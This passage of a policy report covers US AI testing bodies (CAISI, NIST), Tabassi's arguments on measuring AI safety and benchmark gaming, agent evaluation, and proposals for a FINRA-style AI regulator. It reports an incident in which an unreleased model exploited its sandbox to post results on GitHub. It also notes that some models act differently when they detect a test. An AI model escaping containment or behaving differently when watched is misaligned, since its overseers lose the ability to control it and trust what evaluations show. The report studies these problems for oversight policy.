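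CAISI kept evaluating models, although Kratsios wanted to steer it away from evaluation. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On May 5 it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit new models for security testing before release, according to Quartz (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it now had more companies to test than when Kelly left. In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated September 30, 2026, still describes voluntary tests of leading companies' models before deployment.

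It is less certain what the public can learn from the tests. In May, CAISI removed the details of that month's agreements from its website without explanation. In an August 13 letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to research this and publish "as appropriate." Khanna also cited press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments, and he asked Lutnick to justify this. Khanna opposes the administration and was relying on journalists' accounts, but the evidence that CAISI removed the agreement details does not depend on him.

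Two years earlier, McBride had warned that outside interests would compete over NIST's results. If the reports Khanna cited are right, the pressure came instead from NIST's own superiors, who can decide what the agency publishes without having to change any scores.

NIST has also done some of the measurement work that Kratsios asked for. In 2026 it published guidance on the statistics of evaluating language models and on monitoring AI systems after release. On November 24 it requested comments, due by February 22, 2027, on a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the difference that an AI system makes to how well people perform a task. If 40 percent of a group can complete a laboratory procedure with ordinary tools and 55 percent of a similar group can do it with an AI model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The same calculation applies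 to studies of office productivity and of weapons risk, and a center that tests models needs it for both.

### Who leads now

The Senate confirmed Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, as NIST's director on May 18, 2026, and Lutnick swore him in on June 30, according to NIST (2026). Acting directors had led the agency for the previous 18 months.

CAISI has been less settled. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, then replaced him with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the change came during Burns's onboarding, and that a department official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post reported, and MeriTalk repeated, that Burns was asked to resign after the White House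 realized he had worked for Anthropic. According to Khanna's letter, he held the post for four days.

Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, according to MeriTalk. He left after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on July 20 and named Raman acting director of CAISI as well. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that the White House had ousted him. Neither account gives Fall's own reasons.

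The department said in July that it expected to name a new director within weeks. The center's page still lists none, so Raman is the last person publicly put in charge. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make the center a permanent part of NIST by law, which would protect its existence but not its choice of leaders.

By the end of September, CAISI's name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff now write "SI" instead of "AI." The White House also uses the term "super intelligence." In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

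The center reports directly to Raman, not through ITL. Its 2025 task list named ITL as a partner in developing voluntary standards, while the current one refers only to "NIST staff." The center has six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. As of the September update, none was hiring.

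## What Tabassi and Locascio have argued since leaving government

At NIST, Tabassi wrote voluntary guidance. Since moving to Brookings in March 2025, she has worked on the harder problem of a body whose tests could decide whether a company may release an AI model. She thinks such a body could work but doubts that anyone yet knows how to write the tests. Locascio, who has led ANSI since January 2025, has said much less about AI in public.

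### Building the ruler while using it

Tabassi described the problem facing an AI regulator in Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues' *Lawfare Daily* (2026), a podcast interview published on August 18. She said that when the US government set up the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), scientists had more or less settled how to run a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug and who gets the alternative, so the FDA could adopt a method that worked. An AI regulator would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time," while AI changes faster than anyone can finish the ruler.

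Her history is oversimplified. The FDA's regulatory work began in 1906, but the best-known early randomized drug trial came in the late 1940s, and Congress did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. The agency regulated drugs for half a century without a good way to measure whether they worked. This doesn't contradict her description of AI, but it suggests that a regulator can start early and help develop the method of measurement, which is close to what she eventually recommended.

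It is also unclear what AI tests should measure. Measurement science deals with a specified property under specified conditions, and Tabassi's fingerprint score had both. People who test AI talk about measuring "capability," and she asked: capability of what, and in what conditions? A test of how well a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, depends on whether the user is a novice or an expert, which tools the model has, how many attempts it gets and how strong the target's defenses are. Two honest laboratories could make different choices and report very different numbers for the same model.

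### Why a pass does not mean safe

Tabassi said that when a certifier announces that a model has passed, the public takes this to mean the model is safe. She worried about this while NIST was setting up a body that appears in the automatic transcript as "the AC," almost certainly a garbling of the AI Safety Institute's name.

A model that passes every test may still be unsafe. Suppose testers run a model through 200 independent trials and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.5 percent. The testers can therefore rule out only rates higher than that with 95 percent confidence. A rate of 1.5 percent would mean 15,000 failures in a million uses. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

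Even that assumes the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are of a kind the testers never tried, and the model fails on a tenth of them. That adds 1,000 failures per million uses, and running more of the same trials would not reveal them. Kate Klonick, the law professor who conducted the interview, compared this to thalidomide, a nausea drug that looked safe in tests but caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. The harm took months to appear, and nobody knows how long similar harm from AI would take.

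A test can also get worse once people depend on it. Tabassi argued that when a model must pass a benchmark before a company may release it, developers start training for the benchmark, because learning to pass is much easier than being safe. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the training data included the test questions. If the passing score is public, a company can run the test privately and submit a model only when it knows the model will pass.

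A model that fails 1.5 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 200 trials. Suppose a company has a copy of the test and tries it on 20 versions that all fail at that rate. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, and the company can then submit that version. Fresh, secret questions would remove most of this advantage, but they would make it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the test.

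Benchmarks do become less useful in this way. SWE-bench Verified scores models on fixing real software problems, and for a time it was one of the best-known tests of AI coding. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value, according to "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, as one would expect from Tabassi's argument. But many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, so the benchmark had been flawed from the start. And no company needed a good score on it to release a model. Developers would have a much stronger reason to train for a test that their models had to pass before release.

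### Testing AI agents

AI agents, which plan and act through software tools with little supervision, make all of this harder. On October 14, 2025, Brookings, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, brought together more than 40 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society to discuss how to evaluate agents. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues published the findings in April 2026 in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*

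The experts had no agreed definition of an agent, and the organizers advised against spending much effort on one. The organizers thought it more useful to describe how independently a system acts, whether it learns and how it pursues goals. They compared the field to the Wright brothers' first flights, because its demonstrations were impressive but its systems were far less reliable than an airline. An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so a single accuracy score is of little use in judging it. They therefore called for repeated tests of reliability, trials with real users and monitoring after release.

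The organizers also said that because a developer can often improve an agent's score by letting it use more computing power, an evaluation should report the agent's cost along with its score. Good evaluations are expensive too, and the organizers doubted that grants alone could keep independent evaluators in business.

Tabassi had explained the technical difficulty nine days earlier at a public Brookings event, *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026). A tester can give a chatbot a question, score the answer and repeat the experiment. An agent makes a long series of decisions and changes its surroundings as it goes, so two runs from the same starting point may end differently. When several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes another's input, and finding the source of an error can require the full history of what they all did. Small error rates also compound, so an agent that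 gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 fits her account. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased model that received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post the results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured the risks of such long tasks. It concluded that monitors should follow a task as a whole, since steps that look harmless individually can add up to something dangerous.

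The organizers planned a second meeting at Carnegie Mellon in spring 2026 and another at Berkeley in the fall. Brookings' web page for the series, *Agentic AI Evaluation*, describes plans for a research roadmap, standardized benchmarks and open-source tools, but lists no results from either meeting.

### The plan for a FINRA-style body

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US standards body for the most advanced AI models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but companies would later need it to release a model in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that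 the Trump administration was considering a similar plan (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

On July 23, the Council on Foreign Relations published Tabassi's response, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which she wrote with Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and the Council's Kat Duffy. The three accept the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point but argue that its success depends on five questions the proposals leave open.

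| Question | The problem | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would pay the body that judges them, as bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis | Separate the writing of safety specifications, the building of test tools and the evaluations, with separate funding |
| National security | Some findings would be secret, and spies would want them | Let a small cleared group share intelligence without the government writing the tests, and fix three levels of disclosure from the first day |
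| Legitimacy | Allies may reject an American body funded by industry, and the public may distrust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality | Reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect money for studying effects on people's rights |
| Access and talent | Companies decide who sees each model, and they employ most of the experts | Put multiyear funding and model access in the same agreement, and make evaluation a profession with its own careers and conflict-of-interest rules |
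| Measurement | Benchmarks wear out, and a certificate goes out of date when the model changes | Certify processes and continuous monitoring, and call early results provisional |

The most important part of this plan is the separation of funding. AI companies could not fund work to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. They would instead pay for shared test tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. The suggested pair is the RAND Corporation, which has expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has expertise in civil rights.

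FINRA tries to protect its independence mainly through its board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Duffy argued in the interview that this works only if the public governors do not share the industry's interests, which they may. FINRA's record gives her doubts some support. Kahn cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA restricted no high-risk brokerages in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although the firm counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. The firm advises people who sue brokerages, so it is not neutral.

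The plan doesn't specify where the "neutral, non-industry money" would come from, and it is vague about who would pay the evaluators. Tying funding to access would stop a company from quietly withdrawing either one, but it would not affect a company that had never signed an agreement. Binding such a company would take a law or strong government pressure.

Certifying a process is a sensible response to models that change every few weeks. A certificate would show that the company tests each new version, looks for failures after release and fixes them, rather than that a model got a certain score in July. But a company could have excellent procedures and still release a dangerous model, much as it can follow the AI Risk Management Framework and still accept a large risk. In the interview, Duffy warned of "compliance theater." The article leaves it to whoever writes the specifications to decide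 which results are unacceptable.

### Would it be legal, and would it stay private?

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that the FINRA model is itself unconstitutional. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them. FINRA examines brokers, writes rules and enforces federal law, yet its leaders are not appointed that way. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same case in a court brief, so this is an advocate's argument and not a ruling. But a federal appeals court has limited FINRA's powers, finding that it probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

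Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy do not answer the constitutional objection in the article, and Tabassi did not address it in the interview. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a rival design that partly answers it. A government agency would approve every rule before it took effect, hear appeals and be able to punish companies itself. That helps with the doctrine that Congress may not give government power to a private group without government oversight. It does little to address Morgan's complaint, because Thomas also wants board members whom the president cannot remove.

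The authors' design is legally safer if the body only runs tests and publishes results than if failing a test can keep a product off the market. They do not say who would decide whether to block a product.

The Cato Institute worries instead that supervision would solve the legal problem but defeat the purpose of self-regulation. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC's power held in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared that power to a loaded shotgun behind the door. By 1975 Congress had seen enough failures to give the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules. A private AI body that could block a product worth billions would attract the same kind of supervision, along with the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

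Cato would therefore set up several small bodies, each handling one kind of danger under an agency that knows the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. NIST's AI testing center would set a common minimum. The three authors have not replied directly, but they also want to split up the institution, by task instead of by danger. Tabassi's argument about training targets points to a weakness in Cato's version, which is that companies could look for the easiest test among several competing evaluators. Cato acknowledges this and relies on the common minimum to prevent it, but setting a good minimum requires the measurement science that Tabassi says is missing.

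Thomas would change NIST more. He would keep standards work at NIST but move the testing of advanced models to a new supervisor elsewhere in the Commerce Department, because NIST is not a regulator.

### Why certify anything before the science is ready?

Tabassi's own argument raises the objection that if nobody knows how to measure whether a model is safe, a certificate may do more harm than having none, because people will trust it. The paper proposes to "sequence honestly" by starting with processes, saying openly that early evaluations carry only provisional confidence, and requiring the body to revise its methods as the science improves. In the interview, Tabassi added that "we should start somewhere" and improve from there, which had also been her plan at NIST.

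The FDA's early decades suggest that this can work. Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies will keep releasing models whether or not anyone certifies them. But the authors undercut their caution at the end of the article, where they hope that a well-built standard will become "a badge of quality, reliability, safety, and trust." If the public takes "passed" to mean "safe," it is unlikely to notice the word "provisional" on a badge. A plain statement of what the evaluators tested, how often, and what they left out would fit Tabassi's argument better.

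Other critics think the plan requires too little of companies. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role but says they cannot replace public oversight. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is more detailed, and calls for NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies to publish hazard levels for AI within six months, modeled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs.

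These proposals specify more clearly than Tabassi's who can stop a release, but they don't solve her measurement problem. A government scale with five levels of danger still needs a reliable way to tell a level-three model from a level-four one, and six months is very little time to develop it.

### Where the proposal stands

Officials circulated a draft executive order for the White House version, a self-regulatory organization, but it has stalled without enough support inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

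Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its rules would cover how to test models before release, how companies report safety incidents and who qualifies as an outside auditor. 李's Chinese summary of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the planners had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with NIST's testing center. By the start of December, there was no sign that the companies had launched it.

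Certifying outside auditors would be a step toward the separate evaluators that Tabassi and her two co-authors want. But the companies would set up the body that defines the standards, which is what the three most wanted to prevent. They had warned in July that few people at home or abroad would have a reason to honor "an industry stamp."

### Locascio at ANSI

Locascio has said little publicly about AI since she joined ANSI, so her views are hard to compare with Tabassi's in detail. But they started from the same premise. Tabassi's argument about the missing ruler is a stronger version of what Locascio said in 2023 about the limits of measuring trustworthiness.

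Their current institutions differ on who should write the rules. In the voluntary system that ANSI coordinates, companies help write the standards and pay for much of the work by lending their engineers. The July article would bar AI companies from funding safety specifications. This departs from how most American standards are developed, including many that Tabassi worked on at NIST. Locascio may not see a disagreement, since a consensus standard for test methods could coexist with independently funded limits on what a model may do.
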